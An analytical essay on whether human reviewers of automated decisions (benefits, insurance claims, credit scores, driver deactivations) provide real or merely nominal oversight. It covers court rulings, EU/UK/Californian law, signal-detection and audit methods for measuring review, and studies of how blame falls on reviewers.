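The information available to reviewers most likely explains the difference. When the software in Allegheny County read a record as zero, staff could see the correct entry in the county's database, and they also knew what the caller had said. A London officer had little more than the two faces the software had already compared. Extra information is not enough, though, since judges have plenty and most use it badly. Reviewers seem to do best when the tool has a fact wrong and they have evidence of the error, and worst when they have to predict outcomes better than the tool does. If that is right, a benefits officer has a good chance of noticing that a second job on a claimant's record belongs to someone else, but a poor chance of telling which of two similar claimants will commit fraud.

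**Time** may matter just as much, but none of these studies varied it. The Colorado teams had several people in the room and 12 minutes for each family, and the Allegheny County staff had time to look through the records. An officer with 200 files a day may not have time to open the letter.

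## Can the law tell real review from nominal review?

A benefits officer who has the letter in front of her and time to read it may well notice that the second job belongs to someone else. But if she clicks "confirm" on every recommendation and nobody examines what she did, her office still avoids both the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and the duty to explain the system's logic. To close this loophole, a court or regulator has to decide whether she actually reviewed the recommendation.

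The American health insurer Cigna is a good test case. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which checked whether the company accepted the billed test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a company doctor signed the denial, and doctors could sign in batches without opening patients' files. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that PXDX was a simple sorting tool for common, inexpensive procedures, and that patients had already been treated, so nobody was denied care.

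European law did not apply to these claims, but the facts show what each rule can detect. Cigna's reviewers were qualified doctors with the authority to pay a claim, so they would have satisfied a rule based only on their position.

### SCHUFA and scores that decide

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related way around Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a negative score. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

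If the Court had accepted that SCHUFA made no decision, nobody would have owed the loan applicant an explanation of the score, because the lender would not have known how it worked. But the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also confirmed that Article 22 of the GDPR applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

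The Court looked at how often refusals followed poor scores, so it did not have to find out what a bank employee was thinking. It placed the legal duties on the company that knew how the score worked.

A weakness of this test is that a clerk who carefully checks 100 files and agrees with a reliable score in 98 of them leaves nearly the same record as one who checks none. The judgment also doesn't define "strongly". The Court was worried about a gap in protection where an agency, a lender and a borrower are involved, whereas Cigna wrote the list, ran the software and employed the doctors. A European court might apply the same reasoning and treat PXDX's output as the decision, but the SCHUFA ruling does not oblige it to. The court could also ask whether the doctors' involvement was meaningful, as a Dutch court had already done with Uber's staff.

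### Uber, Ola and the burden of proof

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the cases, describes drivers who learned from a notice that Uber had closed their accounts for fraud, without anyone having spoken to them first. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each driver by hand after the software flagged them.

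The court found, as TaxiPoint quotes it, that the human part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". It saw no evidence that the risk team had contacted drivers after a first warning and then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a human in the loop.

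This approach avoids the weakness in the SCHUFA test, because a careful clerk leaves traces such as phone calls, notes and changed decisions. The court also expected Uber to produce that evidence. Drivers could not have shown what happened in an office in Kraków, and claimants will usually have the same problem. Cigna would probably lose under this ruling. It could name a doctor for every denial, but its own records would show that the doctor had not opened the file.

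The drivers won access to information they had requested under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a Dutch case note on the three rulings, the legal researcher Ljubiša Metikoš explains that the court granted most of the requests, which covered the matching of drivers with passengers, the setting of fares and scores for the probability of fraud. The companies had to disclose the factors and their weights in general terms, but in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. They could not use trade secrecy to withhold everything.

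But the court also held that this right covers only decisions that are solely automated. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person finally makes, and that the people affected then have just as much interest in an explanation. He prefers the view of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. On the Amsterdam court's reading, an employer with real reviewers has to explain less than one with nominal reviewers, so companies still have a reason to argue that their reviewers are real. The final AI Act reduces this incentive for the high-risk uses it lists, because Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role even when a person made the decision.

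### Guidance against token reviewers

European regulators adopted their joint guidelines on Article 22 in 2017 and revised them in February 2018, well before both rulings. Cigna's doctors would have the authority and competence the guidelines require, but would not meet the requirement to consider information besides the system's output.

The EDPS would go further and have organisations presume that a decision is automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. One of its examples is HART, a tool that Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's rating.

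Such a presumption would help claimants if it were law, because the organisation would have to disprove it. But the EDPS leaves it to the organisation to notice that its staff rely heavily on the system and then respond with effective oversight. An insurer that accepted reviews of 1.2 seconds per claim would be unlikely to admit such reliance voluntarily. A regulator could not enforce the presumption against the insurer either, because the EDPS offers it only as good practice.

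### The British and Californian definitions

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of things like a person's health, finances or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so the government could settle a disputed arrangement without a court.

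The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fills some of the gap with guidance. It has long advised that a reviewer must take an active part, weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider the input data and take other factors into account. A British insurer that worked as Cigna did would fail all of these tests, though its reviewers might have the authority to disagree with the recommendation.

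The consequences of failing have changed, however. The Act lifts the general ban on solely automated decisions but keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data. The insurer would still face that rule, because diagnoses are health data. A lender with equally inattentive staff could carry on if it told applicants about the decision, let them make their case and gave them a person to complain to. The lender therefore has less reason to employ token reviewers, since removing them no longer makes the decision unlawful, but exposing them also achieves less.

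California has written the most exact definition. Its privacy agency's rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027 if they already use such technology for significant decisions, apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business escapes them by showing human involvement, for which the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
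- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Cigna's doctors would pass the first and third conditions but fail the second, because they could not analyse information in a file they had not opened. This test is better than simply requiring "meaningful" review, since an inspector can ask what other information was relevant and whether the reviewer saw it. It still leaves open how thorough the analysis must be. If a reviewer passes, people lose the notice and the chance to opt out that the rules would otherwise give them. Passing would have mattered less under an earlier draft, which also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, but the agency dropped that wording.

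Cigna might never have to answer the question in California, because the state's privacy statute exempts medical information that federal health privacy law already governs. But another Californian law does fit the case. Since 2025, it has required health insurers to leave decisions on medical necessity to a licensed clinician who considers the patient's history and individual circumstances. This duty applies whatever software the insurer uses, so an insurer can't satisfy it by having a doctor sign decisions without considering the patient's case, though it could still break the law in secret.

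### Sorting human involvement by type

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, think the law is too vague about what people do in these arrangements. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause, ask an outside source called an oracle a question, and continue with the answer. In their version, the oracle is a person. They call a question a "real query" if the person's answer can lead to different outputs. Stopping the program does not count as an output.

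| Type | What the person can do | Counterpart in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | let the program finish or stop it | a total function: the program settles every output by itself |
| Endpoint action | answer one real query, and her answer is the output | a many-one reduction: the problem becomes a single question |
| Involved interaction | answer repeated real queries, with no limit set in advance | a Turing reduction: the program may ask again and again, depending on earlier answers |

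In their example, a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject is trivially monitored. If it offers the fastest, cheapest and most reliable routes, her choice among them is an endpoint action. If it asks why she is travelling and who is coming with her, and ends up suggesting a train, the driver and the planner are in an involved interaction.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more real queries a program puts to a person, the more chances that person has to notice problems and add knowledge the program lacks. They read Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act as ruling out trivial monitoring, because it is neither "meaningful" nor "effective". But they find that the UK and EU texts focus on what a person does at the last stage and do not specify which arrangement would be sufficient. They want the law to require at least endpoint action, and preferably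 involved interaction. In credit scoring, involved interaction could mean asking the reviewer beforehand what should stand in for a missing credit history.

Chiodo and colleagues' criticism of the law is fair, but their types do not match the distinction between real and nominal review. Suppose the benefits software can only propose stopping a payment, and the officer can only let the proposal through or block it. By their definitions she is doing trivial monitoring, although blocking it would save the man's income. Cigna's doctors could pay a claim instead of denying it, which looks like an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues would probably reclassify this as trivial monitoring, as they do with the lender in the SCHUFA case. They say the lender's reviewer considered only the score, which a program could have done as easily. The Court itself relied on how refusals followed scores and did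 not examine what the lender's staff had read. If the type depends on what the reviewer reads, an inspector needs the same evidence as before.

Chiodo and colleagues recognise that it is easy to show that there is a human in the loop but much harder to show how much she will have to do. A program could ask her what 1+1 is, or ask a serious question and ignore her answer. Involved interaction can hide nominal review, because many small exchanges look like engagement even if they barely change the result. It also makes causes harder to trace, since each answer alters the next question. A regulator that required involved interaction might get better decisions but would find it harder to prove that a particular reviewer had contributed nothing.

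### A duty about awareness

Article 14 of the AI Act is the only one of these rules that mentions automation bias, and it requires only that providers enable reviewers to remain aware of it. Laux and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier question whether this can be enforced, and whether lawmakers should have regulated the risk of the bias directly instead of requiring awareness.

Courts often infer what someone knew or intended from what they did, so a duty about a state of mind may be enforceable in principle. But the inference is unusually weak here. If an officer follows a wrong recommendation, she may have forgotten about automation bias, or she may have remembered it, checked the file and made an honest mistake. If she follows a correct one, a court can't infer anything either way from her decision. Even proof that she was fully aware of the bias would not show that she resisted it.

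The duty also falls on the provider, who does not employ the officer. An inspector can check whether the software came with a warning, a manual or a screen that shows contrary evidence, but the warning alone would probably satisfy an inspector who read the duty literally. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable. A standard could then require designs that have reduced over-reliance in tests, and an inspector could check for them. Choosing a design would be hard, though, because making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation has had mixed results.

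Article 14 might not apply to Cigna's system. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but it does not clearly cover a private insurer's check on claims after treatment. Software that only applies rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act.

### What authorities have enforced

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerns decisions made with no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the case. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Uber's software suspended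 drivers it suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings, without any human involvement.

Uber is appealing the fine. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies include human review. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If the courts accept that people were involved, they may have to decide whether that involvement was real. The regulator did not have to decide this because it found no human involvement.

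The 2023 Amsterdam ruling remains the clearest judgment against nominal review, and in practice it led to an order to disclose information. When Uber did not comply, a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case. The penalties were for withholding explanations, not for the quality of the reviews in Kraków.

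Patients have sued Cigna in California, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue, without deciding whether the reviews were unlawful. The patients rely on their insurance terms and on health and consumer law. They also have evidence that few claimants get, because journalists obtained records of how long the doctors spent on reviews. A claimant whose denial letter carries a doctor's name has little reason to suspect that software was involved, so a regulator that waits for complaints about nominal review will probably receive very few.

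## How the effectiveness of review can be measured

A regulator that doesn't want to wait for complaints could inspect the reviewer's powers, information and working conditions, or count how many of the software's mistakes she corrects and how many new ones she makes. Inspection is cheaper, but a reviewer may have everything she needs and still decide badly.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

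- causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when;
- self-control: she can choose any course open to her and carry it through;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and takes proper account of other people's interests.

How much power a reviewer needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while somebody checking software that assesses university applicants may need only to be able to disregard its advice and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as power, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an override that the office ignores by default.

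A reviewer's self-control can fail through no fault of her own, for instance if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Her intentions can be wrong because of malice, or because her employer has given her two aims that can conflict. A hiring manager who must invite the best candidates and also prevent unfairness may only be able to correct an unfair shortlist by adding someone who looks less suitable.

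The same rule can help with one condition and harm another. An officer who has to explain her decisions may read the files more carefully. But if she must write a report only when she overrides the software, she may let a bad score through to avoid the paperwork.

The conditions explain failures well. Cigna's doctors had causal power, but at 1.2 seconds a claim they could not have known enough about the patient. The conditions are harder to use for predicting whether a reviewer will do well, because they require "sufficient" knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting.

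### Hits and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, suggest treating review as a problem in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is a mistake by the software. The theory separates the officer's sensitivity, or how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, from her response bias, or how readily she calls a recommendation wrong given the same evidence.

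Suppose the software recommends stopping 1,000 payments, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong because the claimants are honest. The officer reverses 100 of the 1,000 recommendations.

| | Software was wrong (50) | Software was right (950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer reverses it** | 20 hits | 80 false alarms |
| **Officer lets it stand** | 30 misses | 870 correct confirmations |

The reviewer's decisions increase the number of errors from 50 to 110, even though overriding the software 10% of the time looks vigilant. Thirty honest claimants still lose their money, and 80 people keep payments they have no right to.

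She corrects 20 of the software's 50 wrong recommendations, a hit rate of 40%, and reverses 80 of its 950 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 8.4%. She does more harm than good if she reverses more than 20 right recommendations, so her false-alarm rate can be at most 2.1%. Because the software makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, her hit rate has to be at least 19 times her false-alarm rate, and it is less than five times.

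The officer does better than chance. If she had reversed 100 recommendations at random, she would have corrected about five mistakes and ended up with 140 wrong decisions. Signal detection theory measures her ability with a number called d′ ("d-prime"). To calculate it, a statistician converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and subtracts the second from the first. Someone who guesses scores zero, and the officer scores about 1.1.

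Telling her to override less often would barely reduce the number of wrong decisions if, as the theory usually assumes, the evidence in both kinds of file follows bell curves of equal width. Even at the best possible threshold, she would reverse fewer than two files in 1,000 and correct about one mistake. To reduce wrong decisions substantially, she has to get better at telling the two kinds of file apart, for example by seeing a letter that the software never received.

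Adding up errors treats a wrongly stopped payment and a wrongly continued one as equally bad. A lawmaker might reasonably think that taking an honest person's income is five times worse. If a wrongful reversal counts as one unit of harm, the software's 50 errors add up to 250 units without the officer. With her, the 30 errors she misses add up to 150 and her 80 wrongful reversals add 80, which makes 230. Review now reduces harm slightly, though this leaves out her salary. It reduces harm whenever a system error is more than four times as bad as a wrongful reversal, because she makes four wrongful reversals for each correction.

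The weights also affect how suspicious she should be. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a psychology paper that explains the theory, notes that people can adjust their threshold as the payoffs for hits and false alarms change. One-sided feedback, like the kind bail judges get, can therefore lead officers to use different weights from the lawmaker's.

All this assumes that someone can say which recommendations are wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that anyone testing whether people notice unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. One standard might require the software to flag the same share of every ethnic group, and another might require it to wrongly flag the same share of honest people in each group. If the groups' actual fraud rates differ, software may meet one standard and break the other. An officer's reversal of a flag could then count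 as a hit by the first standard and a false alarm by the second.

### Planted errors

The most direct test is to slip files with known mistakes into the officer's queue and count how many she catches, as airports do with fictional threats in X-ray images. The office also has to include files known to be correct, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

An overseer may reject a faulty recommendation by accident, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models do the reviewing, records a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer names the criterion that the recommendation broke. A benefits office could apply the same test by asking officers to write down what was wrong. If an officer rejected a recommendation because the claimant's handwriting looked honest, her note would show that she had missed the real error, which was that the tax records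 belonged to someone else.

A good test also plants errors in both directions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts corrected deliberately inaccurate scores for students' work, and some of them believed that the scores came from an AI. When a score was too harsh, their corrected marks were 22% further from an objective rating if they thought an AI had given it. There was no clear difference for scores that were too lenient, so a test with only lenient errors would have missed the problem. Because the study measured how far each corrected mark was from the objective rating, it could also capture cases where a teacher noticed a mistake but corrected it too little, such as by raising a mark from 40 to 50 when it should be 70.

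Planting errors to test reviewers has two main weaknesses. The office can plant only the kinds of mistake it already knows about, so a good score shows little about mistakes nobody has imagined. And if it plants errors rarely, it gets too few results to measure an officer's hit rate precisely. An officer who catches four out of ten could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Planting more errors narrows that range but changes the job, because an officer who meets a mistake every hour will be more alert than one who meets one a week.

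*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that AI systems write and test, also recommends having the reviewer look for planted faults without the machine's help, to test whether she still has the skill to do the job. If she catches many faults alone but few when she can see the score, the problem is more likely deference than lack of ability.

### Time and override rates

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because the software probably records it already. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends allowing more time for each decision than a competent reviewer needs, and monitoring the time allowed against the median review time and the length of the queue. An office could find out how much time reviewers need by having several officers work through the same files at their own pace.

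A very short review time can prove that nobody read the file, as it did at Cigna, but a long one is weak evidence of careful review because an officer may leave a file open while doing something else. If the office requires at least five minutes per file, she may learn to wait five minutes before clicking. Average times are misleading too, because a good reviewer might spend twenty seconds on an obvious case and half an hour on a strange one.

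Override rates have a similar weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares them with the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. That is fair over thousands of files, but if the machine is wrong once in 100 files, an officer who has seen only 50 has about a 60% chance of never having met a mistake. An override rate that matches the error rate doesn't show that review is effective either, since an officer could match a 5% error rate by reversing 5% of the files at random.

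### Comparison with people and software working alone

An office can find out what review adds by comparing the software's decisions, the officers' decisions without the software, and the officers' decisions with it. It can easily record the software's decisions by saving each recommendation before anyone sees it. To get the officers' unaided decisions, it has to hide the recommendation in some randomly chosen files.

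The same comparison can show how far people follow advice, even if nobody recorded what they thought first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this by comparing people who had advice with a group who had none. For example, 40 out of 100 officers might stop a payment unaided, and 70 out of 100 might do so after the software recommends it. The advice could have changed the other 60 decisions and changed 30 of them, so the officers accepted it half the time. Whether that is good depends on whether the advice was right, so the study calculates the rate separately for right and wrong advice.

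A drone experiment shows why the results of people working with software should be compared with those of the software alone as well as those of unaided people. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone and chose what to do in ten emergencies. A simulated AI greyed out actions it considered unsafe, leaving six, four, two or only one. People chose better only when one action was left and they had almost nothing to decide. A company that compared these results only with those of unaided people would conclude that oversight was working, although a comparison with the AI alone would show that the person had added nothing.

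The main weakness is the number of files needed. To have a good chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 4% one, an office would need about 6,700 files in each group and would have to know the right answer for every file.

### Auditing finished decisions

In an audit, a second team takes a random sample of finished files and investigates them thoroughly. An audit can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant, and the officer doesn't know which files the team will pick. The auditors should not see her decision or the software's score until they have reached their own view, since either could sway them, as the score may have swayed her.

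The office has to sample the recommendations the reviewer confirmed as well as those she reversed. In the example, the auditors would find 80 mistakes in the 100 recommendations she reversed and about three in a sample of 100 from the 900 she let stand. Complaints are a poor substitute because some of the 30 honest people who lost their payments might complain, but none of the 80 people who kept money they weren't entitled to would.

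Audits are slow and expensive, and they can't show what would have happened under a different decision, such as whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The auditors may also share the office's assumptions. If they too believe that an irregular income suggests fraud, they will confirm the officer's mistakes.

### Should the law require tests?

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposed compulsory tests of human oversight for every high-risk use. The tests would be part of the conformity assessment that a high-risk system has to pass. The simplest test would compare outcomes with and without human oversight. Walter draws on an experiment in which explanations helped more people spot a biased algorithm but did not improve their decisions, so he wants the tests to check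 whether people can correct bad advice as well as recognise it.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine from the same period asked for randomised controlled trials. The two proposals differ on what should happen after a failure. Walter would have the law limit or prohibit human oversight that does not prevent harm or makes it worse. The article would bar the system in its current form if people cannot prevent its biases. Walter's answer makes sense if the software is good and the reviewer harms its results. But if the software is unacceptable without a working reviewer, removing the reviewer would leave claimants worse protected.

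Article 14 as adopted contains no such test. It also puts the main duty on the provider, which is a problem for any test before sale. A software company could show that trained volunteers catch most errors in a quiet room, but it can't know that the benefits office will give its officers 200 files a day, so the office would have to run its own test.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why compulsory tests would be hard to design. At one extreme, an auditor with a checklist could ask whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. This is cheap, but it may not show that oversight works. At the other extreme, experiments with real reviewers could show that, but they need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one setting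 may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether an organisation should repeat the experiments after each software update or change of staff.

They also see a danger in having no concrete standard. Small firms might avoid useful systems because they can't tell whether they would comply, while other organisations could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

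That would miss the officer in the example. She has authority, training and a complete file, so she would pass the checklist while raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 110. Regulators would do better to test some organisations at random, including those with perfect paperwork.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call for "explicit tests of reviewing power" to replace the bare claim that a human is in the loop. Organisations would check whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. They would also set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, and track how often reviewers catch planted errors, override the system or pass a case to someone senior. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a high rate of unchanged approvals may mean either that the system is very good or that the review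 is ceremonial. Planted errors can help tell these apart, because a reviewer should catch a deliberate mistake even when the system is excellent. The article is an argument without new data, so it doesn't show that tracking these figures improves review.

### Where to set the pass mark

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describe three levels of ambition for it. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, she finds the system's errors and decides whether to override them. At the highest, which they call synergy, she and the system together do better than either could alone.

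A fixed hit rate would be a bad pass mark at any of these levels, because an officer who catches 40% of mistakes can still do more harm than good if she also reverses many correct recommendations. A more defensible rule is that review must reduce the total harm from errors compared with the software alone, by more than chance would explain. If the office's staff would do better still without the software, the office should drop it, even if review passes that test. Meeting both requirements amounts to synergy, where people and software together do better than either alone. This is a demanding standard, because people with AI have on average done worse in experiments than the better of the two alone, but an office that claims its reviewers correct the software is claiming to meet it.

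The result depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If a system error counts as five times as bad as a wrongful reversal, the officer reduces the weighted error total from 250 to 230 and passes. If it counts as three times as bad, she raises the total from 150 to 170 and fails. The office should not choose the weight, since it could pick whichever one passed its reviewers. A committee of engineers writing technical standards should not choose it either, because how much an honest claimant's income matters is not an engineering question. A legislature, or a body answerable to one, should set the weight in public before the tests, after hearing from claimants as well as the agency. Experts could then decide how to run the tests, and someone outside the agency should score them.

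Tests should cover the whole oversight arrangement as well as individual overseers. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process, they found a risk that each of two formally appointed overseers would leave the responsibility to the other, which testing them separately would not reveal.

A pass should also expire when the software changes. Suppose an update halves the software's errors from 50 to 25 in 1,000, and the officer's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. If an uncorrected software error counts five times as much as a wrong reversal, the weighted error total is now 125 for the software alone. With her review it is about 157, because she corrects only ten errors and still reverses 82 correct recommendations, so her review now does more harm than good.

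An office that fails the test should have to justify its software as though nobody were checking it. The office may still need officers to hear claimants' objections, a task the test does not measure.

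## Who is blamed when review fails?

Even well-tested reviewers will miss some of the software's mistakes. Elish expected the nearest person to be blamed for these, but her evidence was only a few chosen accidents. Since then, psychologists have asked thousands of people whom they blame in hypothetical cases, and American courts have dealt with two fatal crashes in which a driver was supposed to be supervising the car.

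If Elish is right, we should expect people to blame the person more than the machine when both fail, and the person's presence to reduce the blame on the machine or its maker. Blame also depends on who assigns it. A newspaper reader, an employer and a court have different information and powers, so one could judge the benefits officer harshly and another favourably.

### Blame by the public

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most of the cars, one driver steered while a second watched, ready to step in, and either could be a human or a machine. In the cases relevant here, both made a mistake. The main driver kept heading for the pedestrian and the backup did not intervene. Participants scored, out of 100, how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

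In the first study, 786 people blamed human drivers about 17 points more than machines that made the same mistake. Machines also received less blame when a human was on board. The driving machine scored 68 for blame when another machine watched and 57 when a human watched, though it behaved identically. In a second study, a fully automated car scored 76 and a car with a human backup scored 60.

The gap between human and machine shrank in more realistic tests. It was about 11 points when participants read about the crash in a newspaper article, and under three points when the researchers repeated this with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The smaller gap is probably not due to chance, but it is far too small to show that the public excuses machines. Participants also did not consistently blame the backup more than the main driver, so the studies give little support to the idea that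 blame goes to whoever had the last chance to act.

These experiments cannot show that the blame was unfair, because the stories never described the human as having too little time or information. A person must be in that position, as well as blamed, to be a moral crumple zone.

In their drone experiment, Faas and colleagues varied how many actions overseers could choose from, but they asked the overseers how responsible they themselves felt. In the last of the ten emergencies, every available action led to a crash. Participants who could choose only one action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. How much responsibility participants assigned to the AI's developer did not change significantly with the number of actions.

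Overseers therefore seem to judge themselves partly by how much choice they had, and a second option may be enough to make them feel responsible. Nobody outside the experiment judged them, though, and a journalist writing about the crash might never learn how many working buttons they had.

### Mock jurors and doctors

Doctors who use AI are closer to the benefits officer than drivers are, because they receive a recommendation and decide whether to follow it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the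 same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, while American juries are made up of laypeople.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
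|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In every row, doctors were rated better when the AI agreed with what they did, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised doctors' ratings by about 1.2 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave. In 2023 it raised them by about 0.4. Attitudes may have changed, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

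A doctor who follows bad advice from software looks more reasonable than one who rejects good advice, even though the patient is harmed in both cases. The doctor is therefore safest from blame if she defers, which is a problem for laws meant to make reviewers challenge the software. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau feared that malpractice law would encourage this deference.

Radiologists face a similar problem. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that missing an abnormality the AI had found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI. Penn State adds that the mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI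 had also missed the abnormality, and that telling them the AI's error rates also reduced perceived liability.

Bernstein's team then changed how the radiologist worked. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a scan, leaving the patient with permanent damage. Nearly 75% said he had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan once, compared with 53% when he had looked twice and made the same mistake. So a hospital can reduce the blame on its doctors by adding a step, even if the step doesn't catch more bleeds.

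These studies all measure whether jurors fault the doctor, but none measures how jurors would divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the software company. They therefore show which doctors are most likely to be blamed, but not whether blaming the doctor reduces the blame on the others.

### Two crashes in court

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a dark road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Police said she was watching a television show on her phone, and her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another phone.

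The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her or recognize that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system and relied on Vasquez instead. In Volvo's simulations with that system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs.

The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the agency's chair calling the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

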